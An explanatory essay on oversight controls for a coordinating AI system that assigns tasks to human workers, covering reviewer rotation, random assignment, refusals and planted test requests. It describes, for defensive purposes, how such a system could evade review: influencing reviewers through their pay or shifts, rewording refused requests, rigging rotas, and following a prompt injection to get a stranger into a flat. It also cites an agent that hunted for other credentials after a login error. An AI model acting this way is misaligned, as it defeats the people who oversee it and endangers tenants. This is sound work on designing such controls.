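Many organisations use need-to-know rules to limit the damage from a leak. Suppose a charity is moving Anna to a refuge from her former partner. It tells one driver where to collect her and another where to take her, so that neither can reveal the whole route. A reviewer who sees the whole job knows both addresses, so her former partner needs to bribe or deceive only that person. Whole-job review limits the damage from a hidden plan, but it and need-to-know rules each weaken the other somewhat.

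Review conflicts less with secrecy if someone already knows the whole job. Anna's caseworker at the charity has to know both addresses anyway, so she can review the tasks without anyone else learning both. Each driver still sees only their own part. If only the coordinating system has all the information, review means telling one person the whole plan, which is usually better than letting software run a dangerous job that no human understands.

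The software that links tasks also creates a risk, because a search for Anna's name could give a stalker everything he wants. The marketplace should link tasks automatically, show a reviewer only the groups that reach the threshold, and prevent staff from searching by name. It could also replace names with codes, such as "person 14", and note whether person 14 requested the work. The reviewer would need the name only if she decided to call.

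A principal may also claim that a job is too secret for anyone to review. This will sometimes be true, but a dishonest principal would make the same claim. The principal can propose confidentiality terms for the reviewer, but a dangerous job shouldn't go ahead if no independent person may see the whole of it.

### Tasks on several platforms

The adding-up rule for cash works only within one bank. A person who deposits $9,000 at each of three banks on the same day may be committing a crime, but no single bank receives more than $10,000. Companies that make DNA to order face the same problem when a customer divides an order among several suppliers, because each supplier can screen only the part it receives. Anna's former partner could likewise post each errand on a different marketplace.

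Pooling information seems to help. In Project Aurora, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) found that financial institutions detected money-laundering networks more effectively when they analysed data together than when each worked alone. According to Finextra's *BIS explores use of data tech and collaboration to combat money laundering*, the project compared analysis by separate institutions with national and cross-border analysis, but it used synthetic data, so the results depend on how closely the simulated criminals resembled real ones.

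Sharing data also makes the confidentiality problem worse, because a leak could expose the customers of every platform at once. BIS points to privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse combined data while protecting its contents. Marketplaces could use a secret key to turn each payment card number and address into a code, and send only the codes to a neutral body that looks for matches. Bank transfers already include account numbers that a computer can compare. Errands are harder to match, because one posting may give a street address while another may just describe "the flats behind the station".

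A firm that runs its own coordinating system can solve this more easily by routing every task, for every marketplace, through one program it controls and linking the tasks there before any are sent. This protects an honest principal if the system oversteps or an outsider hijacks it, but it doesn't stop a principal like Anna's former partner, who wouldn't install such software. If he uses four marketplaces and a different card for each, he will probably get all four approvals unless the marketplaces compare their records.

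## Rotating reviewers and assigning them at random

If one reviewer sees all four errands involving Anna, her former partner's system has to persuade only that reviewer. The system would then have an incentive to send that reviewer every later job, which rotation makes difficult.

A reviewer who has dealt with the same requester for years may come to trust it, owe it favours or fear annoying it, and rotation interrupts that relationship. A new reviewer may also question something the previous one had stopped noticing. Rotation also makes bribery less attractive, because a reviewer who took a bribe may not decide the next case.

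A firm can change its reviewers in several ways:

- Scheduled rotation moves people on fixed dates, such as the start of each quarter. They have time to learn the work, but anyone who knows the schedule can exploit it. If an influenced reviewer covers the warehouse from April to June, a coordinating system can save its request about the fire alarm until April.
- Random assignment picks the reviewers for each job after the request arrives, so there is no favourite to wait for. The 1987 workshop on Clark and Wilson's model suggested this as well as regular rotation.
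- Compulsory leave keeps a reviewer away for, say, two weeks while a colleague does her work. It can expose arrangements that need constant attention. If she approves a payment for goods that never arrive every Friday, her stand-in may ask where the goods are. This fails if the work waits for her return or she can approve it from her phone.

### Bribery in the laboratory

In 1998, the German government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts that were vulnerable to corruption. The economist Klaus Abbink tested the idea at the University of Bonn the following year. As Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, describes, pairs of participants played 30 rounds of a game for talers, an invented currency that he exchanged for cash. Each round had three steps:

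1. One player, in the role of a firm, could offer the other, in the role of an official, a bribe of up to nine talers. Making an offer cost two talers.
2. If the official accepted, she received three times what the firm paid. There was also a 0.3% chance that both players would be expelled and lose their earnings.
3. The official chose between an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30. A corrupt decision also cost each of the 16 other participants three talers.

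The official keeps the bribe whatever she decides, and the corrupt decision costs her six talers. Her main selfish reason to make it is the hope of another bribe from the same firm, and rotation removes that hope.

Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs with 54 people he assigned to new pairs every round. The average offer was 2.93 talers in the fixed pairs and 1.65 with rotation. Officials made the corrupt decision in 43.3% of rounds in the fixed pairs and 14.3% with rotation. With rotation, officials were also less likely to return the favour after receiving an offer.

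Abbink's study is good evidence that rotation can disrupt bribery, although the fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment and the study didn't measure the costs of rotation. Corruption still occurred in one round out of seven. Abbink notes that bribery has influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, even though the parties have no later decision on which to exchange favors.

Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, ran a later experiment in which officials had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions.

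AI-directed work differs from these experiments because the reviewers change while the coordinating system stays the same. In Abbink's rotating groups, a firm couldn't find an official again and reward her. A system that schedules work can give a reviewer better shifts in June for an approval in March, even if she has reviewed nothing since. To get the benefit Abbink found, an employer would have to hide the reviewers' identities from the system and remove its control over their pay and hours.

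### Fraud losses and job rotation

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys investigators about frauds people commit against their employers. Its latest survey covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026).

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* counts job rotation and compulsory leave as one control, which was in place in 27% of cases. Organisations with this control had a median loss of $65,000 and a median fraud duration of eight months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months in organisations without it.

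These are correlations, and there is good reason not to treat them as effects. All 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower median losses. The difference was 49% for rotation and leave, and 50% for a code of conduct, which is unlikely to halve losses by itself. Organisations that rotate staff probably differ in other ways too. For example, 32% of organisations with at least 100 employees had rotation or compulsory leave, compared with 8% of smaller ones, and the larger organisations were also more likely to have each of the other controls. Every organisation in the survey had suffered a fraud, so the figures can't show how many frauds rotation prevented.

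The ACFE survey has even less evidence on the effect of leave by itself. Frauds by people who refused to take holidays had a median loss of $250,000, compared with $94,000 for frauds by people who showed no behavioural warning signs. Staying at work may have helped those who refused holidays hide larger frauds, but they may also have held more senior jobs.

Rotation is meant to disrupt collusion, which occurred in 49% of the frauds. The median loss was $224,000 when two or more people took part, compared with $55,000 when one person acted alone. A two-person rule is therefore weaker if the same two people always work together.

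### The cost of a newcomer

Rotation replaces a reviewer who knows the work with one who has to learn it. Studies of company auditors give some idea of how much is lost, because American rules require rotation. The partner in charge of a listed company's audit must hand over to another partner after five years, according to *On the economics of audit partner tenure and rotation*, a working version of a study by Gipper, Hail and Leuz.

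*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, covers 3,300 clients of the six largest American audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor. The published version reports no evidence that audits generally got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh eyes improved them. After a change, audit hours rose and fees fell, but both effects later reversed. The extra hours were presumably spent getting to know the client.

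Audit firms prepare for a partner rotation by having the next partner shadow the current one. This preserves knowledge, but the new partner may also pick up the current partner's assumptions. In a working paper, Gipper and colleagues (2017) found that early changes of partner and switches to another audit firm were more disruptive than scheduled rotations.

These findings weaken the argument that rotation helps by bringing fresh eyes. They are less relevant to corruption, because the study measured the quality of audits in general, and presumably few of the partners were corrupt. All the partners expected a successor to see their work within five years, which may have kept them careful. The study can't show what would happen if one partner stayed for 20 years.

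### Who chooses the reviewer

Who chooses and pays a reviewer may matter more than how often the reviewer changes. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own environmental auditors, often for less than the measurements cost. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested a different system in an experiment with 473 plants. For 233 plants chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had outside experts recheck 20% of their visits. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

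Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for particulates, which are fine solids in smoke, fell just below the legal limit. Independent rechecks found only 19% in that range. Under the new system, the figures were 39% and 14%, so auditors still understated pollution, but much less. The plants in the new system also became cleaner, with particulates averaging under 200 parts per million at the end, compared with over 250 at the other plants.

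The researchers tested these changes together, so the results don't show how much random assignment contributed. But they suggest that a firm shouldn't rely on random assignment alone. A coordinating system that rates the reviewers or decides how much work they get has power over them, much as the factories had power over their auditors.

The random draw also needs protection. At Madagascar's main port, Toamasina, the rules required customs software to assign import declarations to inspectors at random, with some allowance for how quickly each inspector worked. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) counted how often each inspector handled declarations from each customs broker (an agent who deals with customs for importers) and compared the counts with what chance would produce.

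About 10% of declarations had gone to inspectors in breach of the random assignment rule. These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and reported fraud less often. The researchers estimate that the declarations would have yielded 26% more tax without this favourable treatment. The researchers didn't observe any bribes, but the pattern fits a scheme in which brokers paid IT staff or the port manager to assign the inspector they wanted.

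The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs* explains that the corrupt customs inspectors appeared to perform well because they received the most valuable declarations and so collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues. A firm could similarly misjudge its reviewers by rewarding them for the number of requests they clear.

On 18 November 2017, customs handed the draw to an outside company, GasyNet. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared, but they returned about four months later. IT staff had apparently switched off the message that told GasyNet about new declarations, so some declarations never entered the draw. Chalendard and colleagues identified 1,275 of these, about 7% of the total, by comparing GasyNet's list with the list of declarations cleared by customs.

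The researchers caution against strong causal claims, and customs had also disciplined inspectors and suspended the head of IT. Still, the declarations GasyNet assigned showed hardly any suspicious pairings except during a period of strikes, so the outside draw probably worked for the declarations that reached it. A coordinating system could similarly bypass a draw by labelling a dangerous request as routine.

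### Twenty reviewers, four of them influenced

Suppose a firm has 20 reviewers, four of whom are influenced, and it draws two at random for each dangerous request. The first has a 4 in 20 chance of being influenced. If she is, three of the remaining 19 are influenced too, so the chance that the whole pair is influenced is:

4/20 × 3/19 ≈ 3.2%

If the coordinating system could pick the pair, it would choose two of the four every time, and the chance would be 100%.

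The 3.2% applies to a single attempt. If the system can resubmit a refused request and get a new pair each time, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts meets an influenced pair is:

1 − (1 − 0.0316)²⁵ ≈ 55%

With unlimited attempts, random assignment can be worse than a fixed pair. Suppose the firm draws one pair in January and keeps it all year. There is a 3.2% chance that the pair is influenced and approves all 25 harmful requests, and a 96.8% chance that it approves none. Drawing a new pair for each request gives the same average, about 0.8 approvals per 25 attempts, but the chance that at least one request gets through during the year rises to more than half. The two arrangements cost the firm the same on average if the requests are small thefts, but random assignment is worse if the system is trying to obtain a toxic chemical, because one approval may be enough.

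Random assignment protects the firm only if the firm records refusals and acts on them. A harmful request has a 96.8% chance of reaching at least one uninfluenced reviewer on the first attempt, and that reviewer's refusal can start an investigation before a second attempt.

These figures also assume that uninfluenced reviewers never miss a harmful request. If each of them independently misses 10% of harmful requests, a random pair approves one about 7.2% of the time, and at least one of 25 attempts succeeds about 84% of the time. A single attempt would be more likely to succeed if reviewers tended to miss the same requests.

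### When the system knows every reviewer

A coordinating AI system could also influence more reviewers than a person could. A person who wanted to corrupt 20 colleagues would need a lot of time and would risk exposure each time they approached someone. The system could exchange messages with all 20 on the same day, remember what each one questions or accepts, and adapt its requests to each. Rotation could even help it learn, because every reviewer would eventually handle its requests.

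The table shows the chance that at least one attempt meets an influenced pair:

| Influenced reviewers out of 20 | One attempt | Five attempts | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2% | 15% | 55% |
| 8 | 15% | 55% | 98% |
| 12 | 35% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 16 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Rotation can weaken ties between individuals, but it does little against a system that influences most of the pool, so the firm has to limit what the system can learn about its reviewers. The system should submit requests on a fixed form and receive only "approved" or "not approved" in reply, without the reviewer's name. Replies should go out at a set time, because their speed could reveal who was reviewing. The firm should also include some reviewers who have no other dealings with the system, such as staff from another site.

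Anonymity is hard to maintain in a small firm, where the system may be able to guess from the diary who is reviewing. Even with perfect anonymity, the system can learn which wording persuades reviewers in general. This is another reason for one reviewer in each pair to work from source records rather than the system's explanation.

The firm could also apply compulsory leave to the coordinating system by having people run a site for one week a year without the system or its notes. They might notice a regular delivery to an address that no customer recognises. This would be expensive, and if the system had the date in advance, it could avoid doing anything suspicious that week.

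### Making the draw

A system that writes the rota can bias even a fair draw by controlling who is on duty. Suppose only six of the 20 reviewers are on duty on Thursday night, and the system has arranged for all four influenced reviewers to be among them. The chance of drawing two influenced reviewers is now 4/6 × 3/5, or 40%. Someone other than the system has to decide when reviewers work, and the draw should include everyone who is qualified, even if the request has to wait until morning.

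The firm could make the draw as follows:

1. The system submits its complete request, and the provenance log records it.
2. A separate program, run by an outside body such as the firm's insurer, draws two names from a list that the personnel office keeps.
3. The program notifies the two reviewers but doesn't tell the system who they are.
4. The log records the draw and the reason for any replacement. If the system withdraws the request after the draw, the withdrawal counts as a refusal.
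5. Every month, someone outside the system's control compares the draws with the dangerous actions that workers actually carried out.

The system has to submit the request before the draw because it could otherwise wait for a favorable pair. The program also needs random numbers that the system can't predict, such as those from a device that measures electrical noise. If the program calculated them from the time of day, the system might be able to choose a moment that would produce a favorable pair.

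The monthly comparison would reveal actions that skipped the random draw, as it did in Madagascar. The firm should also count how often the program picks each reviewer. With 20 reviewers and 200 requests, it should pick each reviewer about 20 times, and chance would rarely change that count by more than eight or nine. If the program picked one person 40 times, the firm should inspect it.

A random pair still has to understand the work. If only eight of the 20 reviewers know fire alarms well, the firm can draw one person from those eight and one from the other 12, and train the 12 well enough to recognise a bad request. If each group contains two influenced reviewers, the chance that both people drawn are influenced is 2/8 × 2/12, or about 4.2%. That is one percentage point more than before, which seems acceptable in exchange for having an expert in every pair.

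The firm should draw reviewers for each job rather than for each task. If it drew them separately for each of the errands around Anna, the reviewers would again be unable to see the plan. If the system adds a task later, the firm can draw a new pair, but it should show them the whole job.

### When a refused request comes back

A refused request should never reach a new reviewer without the earlier refusal attached. This rule is a proposal based on the arithmetic above, not an established practice. It adds to the requirement that only a named person on the principal's side may reopen a request. That person would attach the original wording, the refusal, any reason the reviewers gave and a list of what has changed since.

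The system could try to avoid the rule by rewording its request. After its request to switch off "the alarm in bay 4" is refused, it might ask a technician to "isolate the sensor circuit by the north loading door". Software can catch this if every request must include the device's number from a register that the system can't edit. For other kinds of work, the software can look for the same recipient, building or target, as it does when it links the tasks in a job.

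A new reviewer who first reads a colleague's refusal may copy it, so she should write down her own judgement before the software shows her the refusal. If she still wants to approve the request after reading it, she should have to name a record that answers her colleague's objection. If the colleague gave no reason, the firm should ask him for one before it reopens the request.

Many refusals will have innocent causes, such as a missing date. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests, a firm with five dangerous requests a week will get about one such refusal every two weeks. These should be quick to resolve, because the named person can add the date and the new pair will see why their colleagues refused.

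Several refusals in one month about the same building deserve more attention, even if the requests seem unrelated. The firm should suspend the system's permission to request dangerous work there until someone has investigated. A principal whose request is refused on one open marketplace could take it to another, so marketplaces that compare task records should also compare refusals.

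## Combining the controls and testing whether they work

Choosing reviewers at random protects a firm only from requests that are sent for review, so someone has to decide which requests to send. People who have to check everything tend to stop checking, so sending every task to two reviewers may not be the safest choice.

Suppose a company maintains 40 blocks of rented flats, and a coordinating system issues 400 tasks a week to its staff and contractors. The company wants to use all six controls without hiring a department to run them.

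### Sorting 400 tasks

The company considers whether it could undo a task within a day, how badly the task could hurt someone, and how many people it could affect. It sets the tier by the worst of the three answers. If the company averaged them, a task that could seriously injure one tenant might count as routine because it affects nobody else.

| Tier | Tasks a week | Examples | Checks | Added time a week |
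|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 360 | Cleaning a stairwell, ordering light bulbs | Log entry and automatic linking to other tasks | None |
| Sensitive | 35 | Turning off a corridor camera, paying a new supplier | Second approver (6 minutes) | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Dangerous | 5 | Changing a lock, entering a flat while the tenant is out | Second approver (6 minutes) and outside confirmation (20 minutes) | 2 hours 10 minutes |

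The second approvals for 40 tasks take four hours a week and the five confirmations take an hour and 40 minutes, so the controls add five hours and 40 minutes of work a week. A second approver for all 400 tasks would need 40 hours, which is a full-time job.

The AI company Anthropic uses similar criteria to grade harm by Claude Code, its programming agent. The scale in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) runs from 0, for a fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* also considers reach. He lets an automated check approve the agent's actions in all his coding but reviews them himself when the work affects other teams.

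The company should sort tasks using fixed registers of its locks, cameras and suppliers, not the coordinating system's description of the tasks. A separate language model could do the sorting, but it would make mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a model that sorted software tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation where the user had banned one category, the model failed to block 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The company should therefore treat any task the registers don't cover as dangerous until a person has sorted it.

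### How often people approve what an AI agent asks

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better measure is how often they approve requests they should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting an automated check that did much better in the same study, and the testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects. But the decline over a session is a good reason to limit how many approvals each reviewer makes. If ten reviewers share the maintenance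 company's 80 weekly approvals (two for each of the 40 tasks), each makes eight a week.

People did better in two smaller experiments. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its assigned task. Those who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. The figure falls to 32% without the one they allowed most often, a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

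Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the information shown to reviewers affects what they approve. Their 80 volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description of the next action. Volunteers who also saw the user's original instructions, the earlier steps and their combined effect approved 24% of them. They also took longer (33 seconds instead of 16) and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Most of the improvement came from seeing more information, and it is uncertain whether arranging it around the combined effect helped.

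These results support showing reviewers the whole job, but nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests still got through. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users may reject a plan because they dislike it, but they are evidently not approving plans by reflex.

Some decisions shouldn't reach a reviewer. Yan let another group set rules in advance, but its members chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved 67% of the excess actions they saw. The maintenance company should ban any action it never needs, such as giving a key to someone it has no contract with.

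### One job through every control

Suppose somebody who wants to get into flat 12 sends the company an email with hidden instructions, and the coordinating system follows them. It invents a leak from flat 12 into flat 8 and creates tasks for a cleaner to photograph the lock on Monday, a technician to turn off the corridor camera on Wednesday, and a newly approved contractor to collect the key and go in while the camera is off.

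| Control | What it catches | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | The system can't release the key, because only the key-keeper can open the cabinet | The key-keeper will hand it over once the approvals arrive |
| Provenance log | The system can't change its story about the leak later | The log accepts the false story |
| Whole-job review | Software links the tasks by flat number and shows that they give a stranger unrecorded access to a home | The cleaner took the photograph before there was anything to link it to, and a leak would explain the rest |
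| Random reviewers | The system can't choose the two people most likely to agree | An honest reviewer can still be wrong |
| Two-person rule | Either reviewer could stop the job | One believes the system's summary, and the other finds a leak report in the repairs database |
| Out-of-band confirmation | The tenant of flat 8, on the number in her lease, says that her ceiling is dry | The photograph already exists |

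The second reviewer worked from a source record, as she should have, but didn't notice that the coordinating system had written it. The call made up for that mistake because the tenant had seen the ceiling herself.

If the tenant of flat 8 had been behind the email, he would have confirmed the leak. The tenant of flat 12 could have objected, but she might have believed that water was running under her floor. A plumber looking at the ceiling would have found out whether there was a leak.

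The refusal should freeze every task linked to flat 12, because an agent may try another way. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several of an agent's requests and then watched it continue with a different approach. The company should also warn the tenant, change her lock and search the log for other keys the system has requested.

### When miss rates multiply

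Suppose three layers of checks each miss 20% of harmful requests. As with two reviewers, these rates can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently, in which case 0.8% of harmful requests get past all three. If the requests that get past the first layer are the harder ones, the second might miss 60% of what reaches it and the third 50%. Then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 6%, would get past all three.

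Anthropic's study gives a rare measurement of this. Its testers missed 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and its automated check missed 116. If the misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the automated check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, perhaps because some commands were hard for either to recognise as dangerous. The automated check caught 89.0% of the commands alone, and adding the testers would have raised that to only 89.6%.

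A layer can also exist in written procedures but not in practice. In 2015, ABC News reported that screeners at American airports had failed 67 of 70 covert tests, in which government investigators posed as passengers and carried mock weapons. One investigator set off the metal detector, but the screener who then searched him missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The inspector general said of the results, "We found layers of security simply missing" (The Washington Times, 2015).

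So the maintenance company should measure how often the whole sequence fails. It should also test later layers with requests that earlier layers are likely to let through, because those are the requests the later layers will have to catch.

### Who runs the controls

The coordinating system could defeat these controls by changing who reviews, what counts as dangerous or which number a reviewer calls. So it must not be able to edit the roster of reviewers, the thresholds, the contact registers or the log. The personnel office can keep the roster, the lettings office can keep the tenants' numbers, and two managers can approve any change to a threshold.

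The system must not set reviewers' deadlines or pay. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than a real preference. A bonus for speed adds to that pressure.

Removing the system's access is safer than giving it a rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check with default rules against letting an agent disable logging or change its own permissions. But the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded what its user had authorised. The post also describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching the computer's files for other credentials. The maintenance company therefore has to keep the passwords for its controls where the coordinating system can't read them.

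The system could still ask a person to make the change, for instance by telling the lettings office that the tenant of flat 8 has a new number. Any request to change a control should count as a dangerous task.

Rosters also go out of date without anyone tampering with them. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) failed to enforce its own rules for vetting workers at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying notices. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds* that inspectors in a separate audit found weak access controls on TSA's computers that could let an attacker into its networks. The maintenance company should remove reviewers from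 the roster on the day they leave, and someone outside the personnel office should compare the roster with the payroll every three months.

### Emergencies

If nobody answers a request, the task normally waits. Anthropic applies the same principle to some unattended runs of Claude Code, where the software denies any action that still needs approval. But waiting can do harm. If a pipe bursts in flat 12 at two in the morning while the tenant is away, the company can't wait for a random draw and a call to her.

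The company could use this procedure, which is a proposal and not an established standard:

1. A person at the building declares the emergency and describes what they can see. The coordinating system can pass on an alarm from a water sensor but can't declare an emergency.
2. The duty manager, whom the personnel office has named for that night, speaks to this person and decides. If the manager doesn't answer within five minutes, a named deputy does it.
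3. The permission covers one action at one address and ends after two hours. Only a second manager can extend it.
4. Two workers go in together and leave the tenant a note. The log records everything as usual.
5. On the next working day, somebody who took no part speaks to the tenant and the workers, and checks that there was a burst pipe.

Nobody needs permission to stop a task, so the procedure applies only to starting one. The company should also count its emergencies. If they rise from one a month to five, either the pipes need replacing or somebody is claiming false emergencies to avoid the controls.

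The time limit matters because people get used to working without a control. Of 16 users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss an AI agent's prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the agent's actions were approved automatically. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions.

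### When leaders lift a control

Senior managers can remove a control without declaring an emergency. In July 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. The department said this would shorten queues, and that newer technology and other security layers would keep standards unchanged. Its inspector general found in covert tests that the scanners couldn't screen shoes effectively, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026).

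The department then restricted a key finding to 13 people chosen by then-secretary Kristi Noem. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that TSA's leaders were not among them, so the agency that had to fix the problem couldn't properly discuss it with the inspectors. Noem testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but the inspector general wrote in March 2026 that he had received no evidence that it had. The policy was still in force in April. The findings are secret, so outsiders can't judge how serious the gap is. Keeping the gap from attackers could justify some secrecy, but it doesn't explain why TSA's leaders couldn't see the finding.

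This case resembles the fraud at Peregrine, whose owner told his bank to discuss the account only with him. In both, the person whose conduct was in question controlled who could learn about it. A manager at the maintenance company who relaxes a control should have to record their name, the reason and an end date. Test results should go directly to the people who can fix the problem and to someone the manager can't overrule, such as the company's insurer.

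### Planting harmful requests

The company can test its controls by planting requests that look harmful and seeing what happens, because it can't learn much by waiting for a real attack. Suppose the safety officer plants a request to enter flat 31. The flat is empty, the key on its hook doesn't open any door, and a colleague plays the tenant. Another colleague waits at the door to end the test if a worker gets that far. Anthropic made its study safe in a similar way. It changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command never ran it.

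Before each test, the safety officer gives the insurer a sealed note with the test request's number, so that somebody whose real attempt failed can't claim it was a test. The request should reach reviewers on the usual form. The coordinating system shouldn't know which requests are tests or see the results, since it could learn from them what gets through.

Employers have long tested staff with fake phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Their experience helps with several practical questions:

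- **Timing.** The researchers in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) sent more than 13,000 test emails over a year and varied the timing, partly so that employees couldn't warn one another.
- **Realism.** A company in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a study of 14,733 employees, cancelled a fake message in the style of a fraudster posing as the chief executive because it caused too much confusion. A planted request shouldn't make anyone believe that a tenant is in danger.
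- **Whom to tell.** Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied tests on 19,789 employees of a Californian health system. Its security, legal and research compliance teams approved the work. Employees knew that tests took place but not when, and the employer assured them that the results wouldn't affect their jobs.
- **Delivery.** In two months of that study, an email filter stopped nearly all the tests meant for one group. The maintenance company should confirm that a planted request reached its reviewers before it counts the request as caught.

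The company should measure misses, false alarms and the time it takes to stop a request. A miss is a planted request that would have gone ahead, even if somebody had doubts about it. Measuring misses alone would reward reviewers who refuse everything. In Anthropic's automated check, a fast filter missed 6.6% of 52 unauthorised actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

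A warning can come too late to prevent harm. In *Phishing in Organizations*, about 10% of employees' reports arrived within five minutes of the test email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. That may be quick enough to protect colleagues from the same email, but a worker can hand over a key in a minute, before most such reports would arrive.

### What 60 clean tests show

Suppose the company plants five requests a month for a year and its controls stop all 60. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the company can be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. With no misses in n tests, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 3/n. A single miss in 60 tests would raise this bound to about 7.7%. Getting it below 1% would take 299 tests without a miss.

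A bound of 5% is weaker than it sounds, because at that rate there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten harmful requests gets through.

The bound also applies only to harms like those the company planted. In the study by Ho and colleagues, 1.8% of employees fell for a fake message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about holiday policy. An employer that sent only the password message to 60 people would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no failures and concluding that its staff were hard to fool. The maintenance company should plant requests involving keys, cameras, payments and chemicals, as well as some harmful jobs made up entirely of tasks that look routine.

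A company learns less from testing the same people repeatedly than from spreading the same number of tests across more people. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analysed 17 phishing tests on 19,341 employees. People who had clicked in one test clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. If one alert pair of reviewers passed sixty tests, the company would therefore still know little about the other eight, so it should use the random draw to choose who receives each test.

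Finally, the calculation assumes that real harmful requests resemble a random sample of the planted ones. A coordinating system that has learned what persuades reviewers would send the requests most likely to pass, and reviewers could miss far more than 5% of those. The company should restart the count whenever the system, the reviewers or the form changes substantially.

### After a miss

Training people who fail a test is the usual response, and it seems to achieve little. Ho and colleagues found that employees who received training when they fell for a test failed later ones only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who received none. In *Phishing in Organizations*, trained employees did slightly worse, perhaps because the training page made some of them feel protected. Adding a short warning at the top of the email worked much better. Employees clicked on 1,427 test emails with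 the warning and 3,964 without it, in groups of about the same size.

If a reviewer approves the request for flat 31, the company should therefore first check what was on her screen. If the form didn't show who wrote the leak report, adding that field will probably help more than vigilance training.

Testing is also wasted if nobody fixes the weaknesses it finds. TSA's own tests had shown similar failures before the inspectors' results became public in 2015, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. DHS OIG (2017) again found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures. GAO's *Aviation Security*, the public version of a report from January 2019, concluded that TSA had improved its covert tests but still needed to address the vulnerabilities they found. The maintenance company should give each fix to its controls an owner and a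 due date, and keep the affected tasks on hold until the controls have stopped a new version of the test request that got through.
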